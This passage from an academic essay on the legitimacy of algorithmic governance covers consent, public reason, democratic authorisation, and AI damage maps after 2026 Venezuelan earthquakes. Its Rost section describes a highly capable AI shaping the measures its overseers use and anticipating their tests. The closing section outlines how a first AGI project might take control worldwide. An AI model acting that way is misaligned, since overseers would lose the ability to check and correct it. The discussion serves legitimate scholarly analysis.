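A. John Simmons makes a related objection to basing authority on an institution's useful work. He imagines a state that annexes part of its neighbour's territory and then governs it well, and he thinks most of us would deny that it has a right to be there. Defenders of the functional view answer that we may be reacting to the violence and injustice of real annexations. To test that answer, suppose a company uses software to quietly take over a city's dispatch channel one weekend, harms no one and sends the crews out competently. Many residents would still think the company had taken something that belonged to the city, which suggests that violence isn't the whole problem with annexation.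 So coordination can explain why crews should follow the company's list that weekend, but it doesn't give the company a claim to keep running dispatch afterwards.

### When a system far exceeds its overseers

All these judgements about who decides better assume that somebody can check. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of governance assume "cognitive comparability", a rough parity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. He thinks nobody needed to state this assumption because it had always held.

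To test the assumption, Rost imagines an AI system far more capable than any human institution. Its constitution limits it to one domain, lets people override or dissolve it, and requires them to reauthorise it periodically. He also assumes the system at least tries to do its job. He finds structural failures on four of six standards. Better institutions might fix two of them, the system's tendency to outgrow its domain and the danger of relying on a single decision-maker. He argues that the other two require new theory. People could not assess justifications they cannot understand, or effectively contest the decisions of a system so much more capable than they are.

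Rost compares this system with a central bank. Legislators can see whether the bank meets its inflation target, question its governors and replace them, so when one check is weak the others may still work. If overseers can't judge a system's performance at all, these checks fail together. Suppose three checks each catch 70 per cent of serious errors. If they are independent, 27 errors in 1,000 get past all three. If all three depend on one team's understanding of the system, and the team misses 30 per cent of the errors, 300 get through.

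The point about checks is convincing, but the claim about comparable minds is too strong. People can often check an answer they could never have found. It may take a powerful computer to plan deliveries to 200 villages with little fuel, but anyone with a map and a calculator can confirm that the route includes every village and that the fuel will last. Eva processed far more forms than any official could, and its designers could still compare its results with random testing. Effective government requires people to be able to evaluate results and act on what they find, and having similar minds is only one way to make that possible. Rost moves towards this view when he suggests restricting such a system to areas where people can assess outcomes. He also distinguishes opacity that better tools or disclosure could remove from reasoning that no human could follow even with full access. The COMPAS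 risk score was opaque in the first way, since courts couldn't inspect it because its developer claimed trade secrecy.

Checking results has limits too. The map shows that the route works, but not whether another route would have reached the hungriest villages sooner. Rost adds that a highly capable system could change the conditions under which people assess it and influence the measures they use. Much simpler software can already change those conditions. For example, a program that sends crews only to its highest-ranked sites leaves little evidence about whom they could have saved elsewhere. Officials can recover some of that evidence by choosing at random between sites with nearly equal scores, but a system far more capable than they are might anticipate such a test.

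As a system's advantage over its overseers grows, it becomes more likely to pass Raz's test, but they become less able to tell whether it does. If authority requires that knowledge, the system has authority only over tasks whose results people can still check. That limit would be hard to maintain. Rost expects legislatures to give the system more tasks each time it does well, and crises to create pressure for it to act outside its mandate. Even if each extension were lawful, it could leave people less able to judge the next one.

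Rost considers the objection that his result is circular because he applies standards that require human understanding to a system he has defined as beyond human understanding. He answers that the same standards give varied results for courts, central banks and emergency powers. That shows the standards can be used to distinguish between human institutions, but an incomprehensible system will still fail any standard that requires comprehension. His argument against instrumentalists doesn't have this weakness. Someone who cares only about outcomes, as Arneson does, still needs a way to measure outcomes that doesn't depend on the system, and a way to notice when the system starts to do worse.

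## Consent, public justification and democratic authorisation

If a good record doesn't give anyone a right to direct other people, that right must come from something else. Stone and Mittelstadt examine three possible sources: the consent of the people affected, reasons those people could all accept, and authorisation through democratic procedures. They don't expect any one of these to suit every automated decision.

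Two systems from the comparison of philosophical tests are useful for trying out the theories. One is the charity's food allocator, which residents depend on entirely. The other is the company's program that ranks 200 research proposals for a public council with 40 grants to give.

### Consent

Consent theorists start from each person's freedom to run her own life. Directing her against her will takes away part of that freedom, but if she has agreed to be directed, complying is one way of using her freedom. Her agreement counts only if she knows what she is agreeing to and has a reasonable alternative.

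Suppose the charity asks 1,000 families to accept its formula and 990 sign. If it then halved everyone's ration and asked again, roughly 990 would probably still sign, because their only alternative is no food. When the number of signatures barely changes as the terms get worse, it reflects how hungry people are and is very weak evidence of what they think of the terms.

John Locke thought people could consent to a government tacitly, even by travelling on its roads. David Hume replied in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep doesn't accept the captain's authority by staying, since he would have to jump into the sea to leave. A family in a food queue is in much the same position, since leaving could mean going hungry.

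Hypothetical consent looks more promising. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because the patient would almost certainly agree, and a rescue crew may assume the same about a man under rubble. But that assumption doesn't cover choosing someone else over him. A defender can answer that everyone would have agreed to a formula that saves the most people before the disaster, when nobody knew who would be trapped. This answer works fairly well for an earthquake that could strike anywhere in a city, but badly for a famine that returns to the same dry districts every few years, because the people there know in advance that they will need the food.

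Opacity is a second problem, because people can't consent to a program they don't know about. Stone and Mittelstadt expect that some of the public will never understand such systems well enough, however good the explanations become. Lazar adds that one person's consent can affect others who never gave theirs. In Togo, researchers used the phone records of surveyed people to help score every other subscriber, and the people surveyed couldn't consent on the others' behalf.

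The case for consent is stronger with the research ranker, because scientists choose to apply and can read the terms first. But suppose 30 of the 200 applicants work in fields with no other funder. Their choice is more like the families' than like the other 170 applicants'. Stone and Mittelstadt argue more generally that poor and marginalised people have the fewest alternatives, so their consent is least likely to be valid. They conclude that consent can at best legitimate low-stakes systems. The applicants' consent also doesn't cover the taxpayers who fund the research.

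It isn't clear that other versions of the social contract support the idea either. In *AI and the Social Contract*, Chung and Schiff (2025) test the use of AI in government against five social contract theories and against explicit, tacit and hypothetical consent. They find shortfalls under all five theories and propose a hybrid that takes accountability from Hobbes, rights from Locke, participation from Rousseau, fairness from Rawls and safeguards against coercion from Nozick. A hybrid gives more faults to look for, but it helps less when its parts conflict, as when most residents vote for a rule that others consider coercive.

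### Reasons that everyone could accept

The philosopher John Rawls expected reasonable people to keep disagreeing about religion, morality and politics. In his view, political power is legitimate when people exercise it under a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. Citizens therefore have to defend those essentials with "public reasons", which draw on shared values such as equal basic liberties and on uncontroversial science.

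*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) extends this idea to automated decisions. Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan, the bank explains how the program works, and the customer rejects its assumptions. The explanation is only a formality if the bank's standards always prevail, but if the customer's always do, anyone with unusual views can veto a sound decision. Binns proposes that both sides look for principles they share.

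This can exclude some decisions altogether. Suppose the charity has one truck and scores each district by severity of hunger and by number of hungry people, both on a scale of 0 to 100:

$$\text{score} = w \times \text{severity} + (1-w) \times \text{numbers}$$

| District | Severity | Numbers | Comes first when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 90 | 40 | w is above 0.56 |
| Plain | 70 | 65 | w is between 0.33 and 0.56 |
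| Port | 30 | 85 | w is below 0.33 |
| Lake | 25 | 60 | never |

Port is worse off than Lake on both measures, so no value of $w$ sends the truck to Lake. If it goes there anyway because the governor's family lives there, the charity can't expect people in the other districts to accept that reason. But someone who gives priority to the hungriest might set $w$ at 0.8, and someone who wants to reach as many people as possible might set it at 0.2. Both weights are reasonable, and they send the truck to different places.

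Stone and Mittelstadt make this incompleteness their main objection. They point out that Rawls meant public reason for fundamental questions, where agreement is easier, and thought most political questions were not fundamental. His examples of ordinary questions include public money for museums and the arts, which is close to research funding. Stone and Mittelstadt allow exceptions for systems that have become part of society's basic structure and for systems used on people who already share many beliefs. A ranker that compares only geology proposals might qualify under the second exception, because geologists largely agree about what good fieldwork is, but one that compares a vaccine trial with a dictionary of a dying language would not.

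Food for people with no other source may well be a fundamental matter, but the table shows that shared reasons can fail to settle even questions of that kind. A defender of public reason can accept this, since ruling out Lake is still useful and public reason doesn't claim to decide everything. But the residents of Ridge, Plain and Port still need some way to settle on $w$.

### An equal say

Voting is the obvious way to authorise governmental power. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that every society must limit people's freedom because their interests conflict, and that the real objection is to some people having more power than others over how those conflicts are resolved. Democratic procedures meet this objection to the extent that they give everyone equal influence.

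Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that people's judgement leans towards their own interests and experience, so even well-meaning people will disagree about what it means to treat everyone as equals. Anyone who imposes her own answer treats her judgement as worth more than other people's. Giving everyone an equal say treats them as equals in a way they can all see, whatever they think of the outcome. In "Democratic Equality and Political Authority" (2014), Daniel Viehoff bases the authority of democratic decisions on the value of living together as equals. If Ridge loses the vote and its young men seize the truck, they use their superior strength to decide who eats. By accepting the result instead, they avoid ruling over the people of Port.

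Democratic authorisation can be defended on grounds of self-government as well as equality. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagines an AI called Landru that designs laws using data about the whole population. Its policies are better than the politicians' and follow public opinion more closely, so the citizens vote in a referendum to let it decide everything. Slater thinks these citizens have lost something, even though by stipulation they like the laws. He compares them to an employer who can feel wronged when her assistant carries out important tasks without being asked, even if she would have requested the same tasks. For Slater, a society is self-governing only if its people regularly authorise the important decisions, with some understanding of what they are authorising.

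Slater doesn't say how often people must vote, though he doubts that once every fifty years would be enough. The question is harder for software, because a program updated monthly changes 48 times between elections held every four years. Voters can't authorise each version, so at most they can authorise limits on how the program may change and someone to enforce those limits. Slater also counts electing representatives as a form of authorisation, so his argument is stronger against an AI that replaces an elected government than against one that the government uses and can discard.

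Equal votes can still produce a bad allocation. If Port has 60,000 voters and the other districts have 40,000 combined, Port's voters can send the truck to their own district every day. Christiano treats such permanent minorities as a limit on democratic authority, because people who always lose aren't being treated as equals. Wealth also gives some citizens far more influence than others. Stone and Mittelstadt answer that legitimacy comes in degrees, so an imperfect vote confers some legitimacy, though a sufficiently unequal procedure confers none.

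The research council can trace its position to an elected parliament, but the charity may have no such link. Nobody can hold an election in the middle of a famine, but a parliament can decide beforehand who will distribute food and under what rules. Where there is no functioning democracy, this theory gives nobody the right to ration food, even though people still need to eat. Stone and Mittelstadt discuss a similar case, the laws against murder in apartheid South Africa. Enforcing them was justified because it prevented murders, but this did not make the regime legitimate. A charity in a country without elections may likewise be right to distribute food, but the residents can still validly complain that they have no say.

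### How far authority passes down

A parliament's right to fund research doesn't imply that a company it has never heard of may decide what counts as good research. Stone and Mittelstadt draw an analogy with insurance. Legislators decide who may sell insurance, how much capital an insurer must hold and which kinds of discrimination are illegal, and insurers set premiums within those limits. Legislators and regulators could similarly set limits for automated systems and leave the technical work to experts. This is a good answer to the worry that democratic control would require voters to choose algorithms.

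The comparison gives less support for setting wide limits. A customer who dislikes her premium can often try another insurer, but a scientist can't ask the council to score her proposal with a different ranker. The choices left to the supplier also determine who gets public money. Suppose parliament tells the council to fund excellent research that benefits the country. An engineer at the supplier later changes how the ranker measures benefit, and nine of the 40 grants move from engineering to social science as a result.

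| Choice | Who makes it | Does parliament's authority extend to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fund excellent and beneficial research | Parliament | Yes |
| Count excellence for 60 per cent and benefit for 40 | The council | Yes, because parliament gave it this job and can correct it |
| Measure benefit by counting patents | The company | Only if the council understood and approved it |
| Count citations in policy documents instead | An engineer | No, if nobody told the council |

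The engineer may have improved the measure, but those nine grants depend on a policy choice that nobody with authority made. Nobody could have corrected it, because nobody outside the company knew about it. If the council finds out and approves of the new measure, it can authorise it for the next round, but it would still need to reconsider the grants it has already awarded.

Lazar holds that subcontractors clearly lack the authority to adapt laws as they implement them. He wants an audit trail that connects each decision to whoever made it, then to whoever authorised that person, and so on back to the people. In his example, governments left much of the enforcement of online copyright to digital platforms. The platforms are liable if they leave pirated material up, so they remove too much. In his view, they are rewriting copyright law without authorisation.

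Keeping formal responsibility with the public body doesn't solve this. *The contractual vacuum*, a paper on how governments buy AI, argues that administrative law assumes a decision-maker who has the records and reasons for a decision. Outsourcing can leave the council responsible while the company holds that information. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* describes proposals to address this through documentation, system logs and clear duties for public bodies, even when they use outside tools. A log would show that the engineer made the change, but it couldn't authorise the change.

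*The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* compares opaque models with privatisation because both separate decisions from the public. Building the ranker in-house wouldn't prevent this if nobody there understood it.

### Lazar's argument for publicity

The audit trail belongs to a larger argument, which Lazar builds on three values. The first is individual liberty, by which he means protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it. He adds relational equality, which people have when they and their institutions treat one another as moral equals, and collective self-determination, a people's ability to shape the terms of its shared life. Someone with power over you could interfere with you wrongly, stands above you, and controls something that you and others might have decided together. A sufficiently good result can outweigh these objections, but Lazar thinks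 it leaves them standing. To remove them, power needs good answers to three separate questions:

- **What is it for?** The charity must use its program for a justified end, such as feeding the hungriest people.
- **How do its holders use it?** They must stay within set limits, apply rules that people can know in advance, treat like cases alike, and let people challenge decisions and ultimately replace the decision-makers.
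- **Who holds it?** For high-stakes governing power, Lazar thinks the holders need authorisation from the governed through democratic processes.

A good answer to one question can't make up for a bad answer to another. Lazar then argues that the second and third questions create a publicity requirement, meaning that the people who authorise power must be able to find out whether its holders meet these standards. He imagines a state that does everything well but whose citizens can't discover whether it is acting legitimately. They couldn't hold it to account, because they couldn't detect a breach. Their authorisation would also have the same defects as secret consent. If A lets B borrow her car and tells nobody, a neighbour who sees B driving off has good reason to stop him. B needs the keys or confirmation from A to show that he has permission, and people need to know if A has changed her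 mind.

Authority goes further than permission, because it gives people reasons to do as they are told. Lazar imagines a town that decides to appoint 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up litter that you didn't drop. If she had authority, her order would give you a reason to do it. But neither you nor any bystander can establish that she has any, and Lazar concludes that the town failed to give her authority.

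A sceptic could say that she has authority but can't prove it, like an undercover police officer whose legal powers strangers can't verify. But a court can later check the police force's records, whereas the town has nothing to check. The example therefore supports requiring that someone acting for the public can trace an appointment. It gives less support to requiring that everyone can verify authority on the spot, which would be a hard standard for a relief driver to meet in a flood.

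Lazar also makes the bolder claim that if you can't tell whether someone is treating you as an equal, they aren't. A patient in a blinded drug trial can't tell whether she got the drug or a placebo, yet nobody is treating her as an inferior. But she knows that her treatment was chosen at random, which is roughly the knowledge Lazar asks for. He requires the powerful to be able to explain the decision system well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to judge its legitimacy, but not to explain every decision or a model's inner workings.

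They owe this explanation primarily to the political community, not only to the person a decision affects. A family that the charity rightly feeds under a secret formula may have nothing to complain about, but everybody else does, because they have a right to determine who exercises power over them and how. An adequate explanation would cover the rules, the data, the people responsible, whether similar cases are treated alike, and how easily the results could have been different. Suppose two rankers match expert panels equally well on past proposals but disagree about ten of the 40 grants. The council would have to admit that, for those ten, it could just as well have used the other ranker.

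Most patients would prefer a treatment that works better to one that doctors can explain. Lazar argues that results can matter more than explanations in medicine because trials can verify the treatment, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. Greece's border program came fairly close to meeting these conditions, since its results were measurable and its aim was widely shared. The research ranker does worse. The council never learns what the 160 rejected proposals would have discovered, unless it funds a few of them at random and waits years, and the company may care more about keeping its contract than about science.

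Another objection is that applicants who know the criteria will tailor their proposals to them. Lazar would let the council explain sensitive details to the public's representatives in private. That protects the ranking, but citizens must then trust a committee. The committee therefore needs members who can understand the details.

### Whether opacity makes rule by algorithm illegitimate

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of decision-making. Legitimacy, in his view, requires that people can participate in decisions and understand them, and reliance on algorithms limits both. He uses "algocracy" for a system of governance in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part. He distinguishes the hidden collection of data, which is mainly a privacy problem, from opacity,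 which he thinks is at least as serious.

Danaher thinks people must be able to examine the factors that produce a system's results, not just know its purpose, though they needn't follow every detail. He says this is difficult because companies and agencies keep programs secret, machine learning produces rules that are hard to interpret, and programmers build each program on top of many others.

His example is an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space, so a book may sit beside a saucepan. Workers can't find anything without the software. The example is less worrying than he suggests, because the rule is simple even though no one could memorise its results, and anyone can check whether the right parcel goes out. A food program could work similarly. It could have thousands of delivery routes, too many for anyone to remember, and a published rule that anyone can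 compare with what arrived. The danger is greater when the rule itself is obscure, as when a system ranks research by signs of promise it has learned for itself.

The first premise may also be too strict, since few citizens understand the tax code. Lazar's standard is easier to defend because it requires only what a competent citizen needs to judge legitimacy. But Danaher's conclusion is more cautious than the word "threat" implies. He thinks both results and procedures contribute to legitimacy, and he accepts that algorithms can catch tax evaders and might reduce officials' biases. Dismantling them would also involve a moral loss. He considers ways of keeping people involved, such as human review, but doubts that any would be enough alone.

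Mikhail Volkov's *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues mainly against Danaher. It holds that opacity is harmful because it leads to breaches of duty. Since algorithms don't seem to have such duties, Volkov concludes that the standards for human rulers apply to them with less force, and that critics of algocracy need a different argument.

A Dutch case supports the first half of this reply. According to *The contractual vacuum*, the District Court of The Hague held that a system for detecting welfare fraud violated the right to private life because its interference with that right was not transparent or foreseeable enough. Opacity mattered because it left people unable to foresee or contest what the state was doing to them; the court didn't object to complexity in general.

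Lazar and Volkov would disagree about a case without any such violation. Suppose a council uses a sealed formula for ten years and, by luck, every result is one that a fair and open process would have reached. Lazar compares relying on opaque processes to living by a horoscope. A person who does so may have a fine life, but she is less in charge of it than someone who understands her choices. He would therefore fault the council's rule despite its results. On Volkov's account, the rule is at fault only if the secrecy violated something the council owed the public. But if citizens have a right to know how their council decides, sealing the formula violated that right from the first day, and Lazar and Volkov would both fault the council. Much of the dispute depends on whether people have that right, and Lazar's argument from authorisation is a good reason to think they do when somebody governs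 in their name.

The second half of the reply is weaker, because the people who put a program in charge keep the duties that it lacks. Volkov's point would matter more if an algorithm ruled with no people behind it. Even then, if standards of legitimacy didn't apply to the algorithm, its rule couldn't be illegitimate, but it would also have no right to rule, and people would have no more duty to obey it than to obey a storm.

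Volkov is right that critics shouldn't rely only on opacity, because some objections would remain even if a system were fully explained. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on its officials' capacity to resist from within. Fifty officers told to apply a cruel rule may argue, delay or resign, but a program applies it in every district the same day, even if everyone understands the code. Such resistance has not always served good ends, since officials in the American South also used it to obstruct school desegregation. A government that replaces the officers with a program loses both kinds of resistance, and it would need to give someone else the power to stop the program.

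## Systems owned by companies or working across borders

Democratic authorisation requires a public that can vote on who decides. This is hard to achieve when a company in one country maps disaster damage in another, and a UN office passes the map to charities based in several more. No parliament represents everyone involved, and the company can start work without a vote.

### Who decided what after Venezuela's earthquakes

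Two earthquakes struck Venezuela on 24 June 2026. By late August the interim government had counted 6,509 deaths, according to The Rio Times' *US Diplomat Praises Venezuela Quake Aid Work* (2026). Microsoft's AI for Good Lab mapped the damage with a tool called HASTE, and Catholic Relief Services and Caritas Venezuela used the maps to prioritise aid. Ya Libnan reports that OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, distributed the lab's analysis through its network.

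Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *HASTE*, explain how the lab makes such a map. Once an analyst has labelled part of an image and trained a model on it, HASTE classifies every pixel and overlays the result on an existing map of building outlines. It then computes a damage fraction for each building $b$:

$$d_b = \frac{\text{pixels in } b \text{ predicted damaged}}{\text{usable pixels in } b}$$

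Someone has to choose the fraction of damaged pixels above which a building counts as damaged. A house with 30 per cent of its pixels marked as damage counts if the threshold is 20 per cent, but not if it is 40. A house built after the outlines were drawn is left out of the count.

The lab used five images from three satellite companies, covering about 210 square kilometres of the La Guaira coast. Robinson and colleagues name the national disaster agency as a partner for the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey but name no partner for Venezuela, so the lab probably chose the area itself, within what the satellites had photographed. ACAPS's *Pre-existing vulnerabilities, access constraints and anticipated impact in earthquake-affected areas* (2026) compares several damage estimates, all of which put La Guaira first. The estimates differ on whether Carabobo or the capital came second, and the lab's map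 couldn't help a charity choose between those two because it covered only the La Guaira coast.

The lab's count also changed. Pulzo's *Gigante tecnológico usó inteligencia artificial para rescate de desaparecidos en Venezuela* (2026) reports that the first map, of the town of Catia La Mar, flagged 9,134 of 29,027 buildings. Nueva Prensa's *Microsoft utiliza inteligencia artificial para evaluar daños en edificaciones* reports that the later map covered the whole coast, including Catia La Mar, but flagged only 8,410 of 72,162. If the later map covered every building on the first, at least 724 buildings that had been flagged no longer were. Clouds may account for some of these, since they hid about 3,000 buildings from the later map. Estimates from other sources differed even more. ARY News' *Over 58,000 buildings likely damaged, destroyed in Venezuela* (2026) contrasts a radar estimate of about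 58,870 buildings across the whole region with the 855 that the president of the National Assembly had reported.

The charities could have ignored Microsoft's map, and OCHA could have declined to pass it on. Rescue teams kept their own command. OCHA's *Earthquake Situation in Venezuela* (2026) lists at least 51 teams from 28 countries and describes the office's role as coordination support. A presidential commission assessed which homes were fit to live in, so the state kept the decision that most resembled an order. Residents had much less control. If the map missed a family's collapsed building, the family could not refuse the map and had no obvious person to complain to.

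Maps were also available through a public arrangement, the International Charter, under which space agencies supply satellite images after disasters. According to International Charter Space and Major Disasters' *Earthquake in Venezuela* (2026), a UN institute requested the Charter's help on OCHA's behalf the day after the earthquakes, and a project manager from Venezuela's own space agency ran the work. As far as the Microsoft lab's account shows, Microsoft itself decided to make its map and ran the work.

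### Warnings that go straight to the public

Google often reaches people directly, without going through a charity or a UN office. *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* (Matias and Brandt, 2026) describes river-flood forecasts up to seven days ahead for more than two billion people in around 150 countries. Google also maps active wildfires in 34 countries and shows their boundaries to people searching or driving. Official alert agencies in over 100 countries work with Google to deliver warnings to its users. Even if all of those countries get flood forecasts, dozens of others may get the forecasts without a partner agency.

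Suppose a valley has two roads out, and Google's map on everyone's phone shows a fire across one of them. Most drivers will take the other. If the map misplaces the fire's boundary by a kilometre, they may end up queuing on the more dangerous road, although no official sent them there. Google has coordinated several thousand people by shaping what they believe, without giving an order.

| | HASTE in Venezuela | Google's flood and fire warnings |
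|---|---|---|
| Who chose where to map or forecast | Apparently Microsoft's lab, within the available images | Google, within the available data |
| Who used the results | Charities, partly through OCHA's network | Alert agencies and the public |
| Who could refuse them | OCHA, charities and rescue teams | Agencies and individual users |
| Who had the weakest position | Residents whose buildings the map missed | People with no other source of warnings |

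Dependence matters in the last row, as it does for the aid organisations Rubenstein calls partly governmental. Google's model can forecast floods on rivers that have no physical gauge. People along these rivers gain the most from it, but they have no local measurement to check the predicted water level against. American limits on private delegation don't help them, because no government gave Google this job.

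### Buchanan and Keohane's standard for global institutions

In "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard for institutions with power over more than one public, such as the World Trade Organization. They think the consent of states is not enough to make such an institution legitimate, because many governments don't represent their people. Worldwide democracy would be a better source of legitimacy, in their view, but it isn't currently feasible. So they look for conditions that people with different views of justice could all use in deciding whether to support an institution.

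They hold that a legitimate institution has a right to make rules, and that other people have a reason to comply or at least not to interfere. OCHA did not make a rule when it circulated a map that charities could ignore. The standard would apply more directly if the charities had agreed to divide the coast according to the map, because each would then expect the others to keep to their shares. The test below applies to that possible arrangement, in which Microsoft makes the map and OCHA circulates it as the common basis for aid.

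Minimal moral acceptability requires that an institution not persist in serious injustice, especially by violating basic human rights. On the available evidence, the arrangement easily meets this standard, since the map shows damaged buildings and does not identify residents. A city under bombardment would be a harder case, because an attacking army could use the same map to find buildings that were still standing.

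Under comparative benefit, doing some good isn't enough if a feasible and morally acceptable alternative would do much more. HASTE is fast. After the 2023 fire in Lahaina, Hawaii, the lab delivered an assessment four hours after the images became available. But there were alternatives in Venezuela. UNDP's *The Power of Data* (2026) describes how the UN's development agency started its own rapid assessment within hours, also using satellite images and AI. According to UNDP, its debris estimate, refined to 2.1 million tonnes by mid-July, became the basis for national planning. A UN body can also use a company's technology without leaving the assessment to the company. UN Global Pulse's *AI from Google Research and UN boosts humanitarian disaster response* describes a tool that assists experts at UNOSAT, the UN's satellite centre. In tests on nine emergencies, the tool let them cover seven times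 the area in a sixth of the time.

Accuracy is the more serious doubt. When outside researchers checked the lab's 2023 map of Turkey against the known condition of health facilities, it had correctly identified 94 per cent of the undamaged ones but only 43 per cent of the damaged ones. At those rates, in a region with 1,000 clinics, 200 of them damaged, the map would identify 86 of the damaged clinics, miss the other 114, and wrongly mark 48 undamaged clinics as damaged. The share of damaged facilities identified rose to 71 per cent when the researchers combined predictions over an area, so the map is better for choosing neighbourhoods than buildings. It very probably helps when used alongside other maps, but an office that relied on it alone would have a much weaker claim to comparative benefit.

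Institutional integrity fails when an institution's conduct departs badly from the goals and procedures it announces. Microsoft does well by this standard. It called its Venezuelan results preliminary and said that checks on the ground would be essential, and Robinson and colleagues report the unflattering Turkish result themselves. But this caution partly depends on what other people do. If OCHA's network treated the map as final, Microsoft's disclaimer wouldn't protect the people the map missed.

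Buchanan and Keohane also want institutions to be open to contestation. An institution should release enough reliable information for outsiders to judge whether it meets the other conditions, and to challenge its goals as well as its performance. Anyone can download HASTE's code and the Venezuelan data. ENTER.CO's *Microsoft revela qué zonas sufrieron más daños tras los terremotos en Venezuela* (2026) reports that Microsoft compared its predictions with damage reports from residents. Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team's *Validated damage areas* describes a separate check of AI damage detections by volunteers. Several volunteers marked each area "damaged" or "not sure", and the project confirmed the damage if more than half chose "damaged".

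Volunteers who review places where a program has reported damage can expose false alarms, but they won't come across buildings it missed, and misses were the more common error in the Turkish example. People who downloaded the data also couldn't change which stretch of coast the lab had mapped. The arrangement therefore makes it easier to challenge results than priorities.

Buchanan and Keohane also require that the institution have the continuing consent of democratic states. OCHA arguably has this consent through the UN. Microsoft's lab can choose which disaster to work on next without it, so the weakest part of the arrangement is its dependence on a supplier whose choices no group of states supervises.

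### A chain back to the people affected

A standard based largely on performance leaves out whether the people affected had a chance to take part as equals in setting the aims. Eva Erman and Markus Furendal (2023) consider this essential in *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction Between ‘Governance of AI’*. They separate governance *of* AI, such as the EU's AI Act, from governance *by* AI, as when an agency uses software to decide who gets welfare. They argue that both can be legitimate, but that neither is made legitimate by good results alone.

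They distinguish two kinds of public body. Citizens directly empower an *authorised entity*, such as an elected parliament, which sets goals and makes coercive law. It can delegate administrative work to a *mandated entity*, which may delegate some of it further. Each grant of power is a link in a "legitimacy chain" back to the people. Their example of a body outside any such chain is Microsoft. Its principles for responsible AI may closely resemble the EU's and influence more products, but citizens can trace only the EU's rules back to their own votes.

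The same argument applies to damage maps. OCHA's mandate comes from the UN General Assembly, where governments have seats, and some of those governments answer to voters. This chain of authorisation is long, and it is weakest for the Venezuelans, whose interim government may not have had the kind of authorisation Erman and Furendal require. Microsoft's lab is part of the chain only if a public body asks it to do a defined job. OCHA endorses a finished map to some extent by circulating it, but that doesn't authorise the earlier choice of what to map.

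Erman and Furendal accept that an AI system could itself be a mandated entity, working on set questions within an existing legal framework. They deny that it could be an authorised one, even if it decided better than people do. One objection is that citizens might authorise an AI to take future decisions, just as they authorise members of parliament. Erman and Furendal reply that this assumes an existing agenda, when people should settle the agenda together. Their reply is strong against handing a whole government to a program, but weaker against a referendum that lets a program set food priorities for one year, because the voters would have chosen both the subject and the limit.

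Erman and Furendal's account differs most from Buchanan and Keohane's where democracy is weakest. Under Erman and Furendal's account, as under other theories of democratic authorisation, nobody has a right to govern relief in a dictatorship, whereas Buchanan and Keohane can accept a competent and open UN office there. Buchanan and Keohane's standard seems demanding enough for a map that users are free to ignore. But when a map determines who gets food, the people served last have a real grievance about the lack of democratic authorisation, because they had no part in setting the priorities they live under.

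### Whether help needs a mandate

Philanthropy raises the same problem in a more benign form. In *Just Giving* (2018), the political theorist Rob Reich argues that large-scale giving is an exercise of power with little accountability. Voters can't remove a donor, customers can't take their business elsewhere, and taxpayers subsidise the gift through deductions. The subsidy point applies better to private foundations than to a company's laboratory, whose costs the company might deduct as ordinary business expenses anyway. Reich still supports keeping foundations, which he thinks can serve democracy by funding long and risky experiments that governments and businesses avoid.

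Emma Saunders-Hastings, in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), is more concerned with the relationships that gifts create. A well-meaning donor can still put recipients in a subordinate position, by deciding for them what they need or by taking over a choice that belonged to the public. On her view, this can make a useful gift objectionable, though it may still be worth accepting.

The choice of which disasters to help with shows what worries them. Microsoft's lab has supported 31 responses since early 2023, while 2025 alone had more than 350 major weather-related disasters, according to Matias and Brandt. Many of those disasters may not have needed a map, and the lab has worked in Libya, Madagascar and Myanmar as well as in Los Angeles. But choosing about ten disasters a year from several hundred sets priorities, and the people affected by the others have no say in them.

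Free help can also create dependence. Microsoft offers relief organisations trial licences for its software after disasters. Suppose 40 agencies move their records onto a free platform, and moving them elsewhere would take each agency 50 hours. When the trial ends, the agencies must either pay or spend a combined 2,000 hours leaving, perhaps while people are still living in tents. The Times of Israel's *How an Israeli workplace productivity company wound up on the front lines* describes another donor, the foundation of the software company Monday.com, which sent teams to Venezuela to help responders organise their information. The foundation's legal form lets the company keep effective control of it. Myriam Kuperman, who heads its emergency response team, says the team starts by trying to understand an organisation's problems, which partly addresses Saunders-Hastings's concern about paternalism.

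The reply is that people trapped under rubble need help before anyone settles how the helpers should be held accountable. *AI powers citizen-led disaster relief from afar for Venezuela*, by Fernández and Hernández, describes how Jorge Bastidas, a Venezuelan programmer in Buenos Aires, and a team of six built a website for finding missing relatives while the interim government was slow to act. "Who knew when the government was going to respond?" he asked. If the team had needed a mandate from that government, officials who were failing to help could have blocked the website.

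This reply is right that someone can start such a project without permission. It also justifies Microsoft's first map, which added information and stopped nobody from making another. It is less persuasive about what happens later. If Bastidas's site became the only register of the missing, and hospitals stopped reporting to any other, he would have power over families that his good intentions alone could not justify. Reich and Saunders-Hastings can accept that he didn't need to wait for permission and still say that he would by then owe those families some control over the register, and that the government should have been ready to run one.

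### The first AGI project as a world government

Much larger stakes are involved in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note that its writer calls work in progress. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The note argues that the first project to build it might become a de facto world government without anyone planning this. The argument has three premises:

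1. The builders can make AGI do what they intend. The project then has to decide whose word is final, and the obvious answer is its own governing board.
2. AGI speeds up AI research so much that far more capable systems, or superintelligence, soon follow. Forethought calls this an intelligence explosion.
3. No one checks the project in time. Its systems could then automate nearly the whole economy, build an army or disarm other powers, so the project would decide what happens next.

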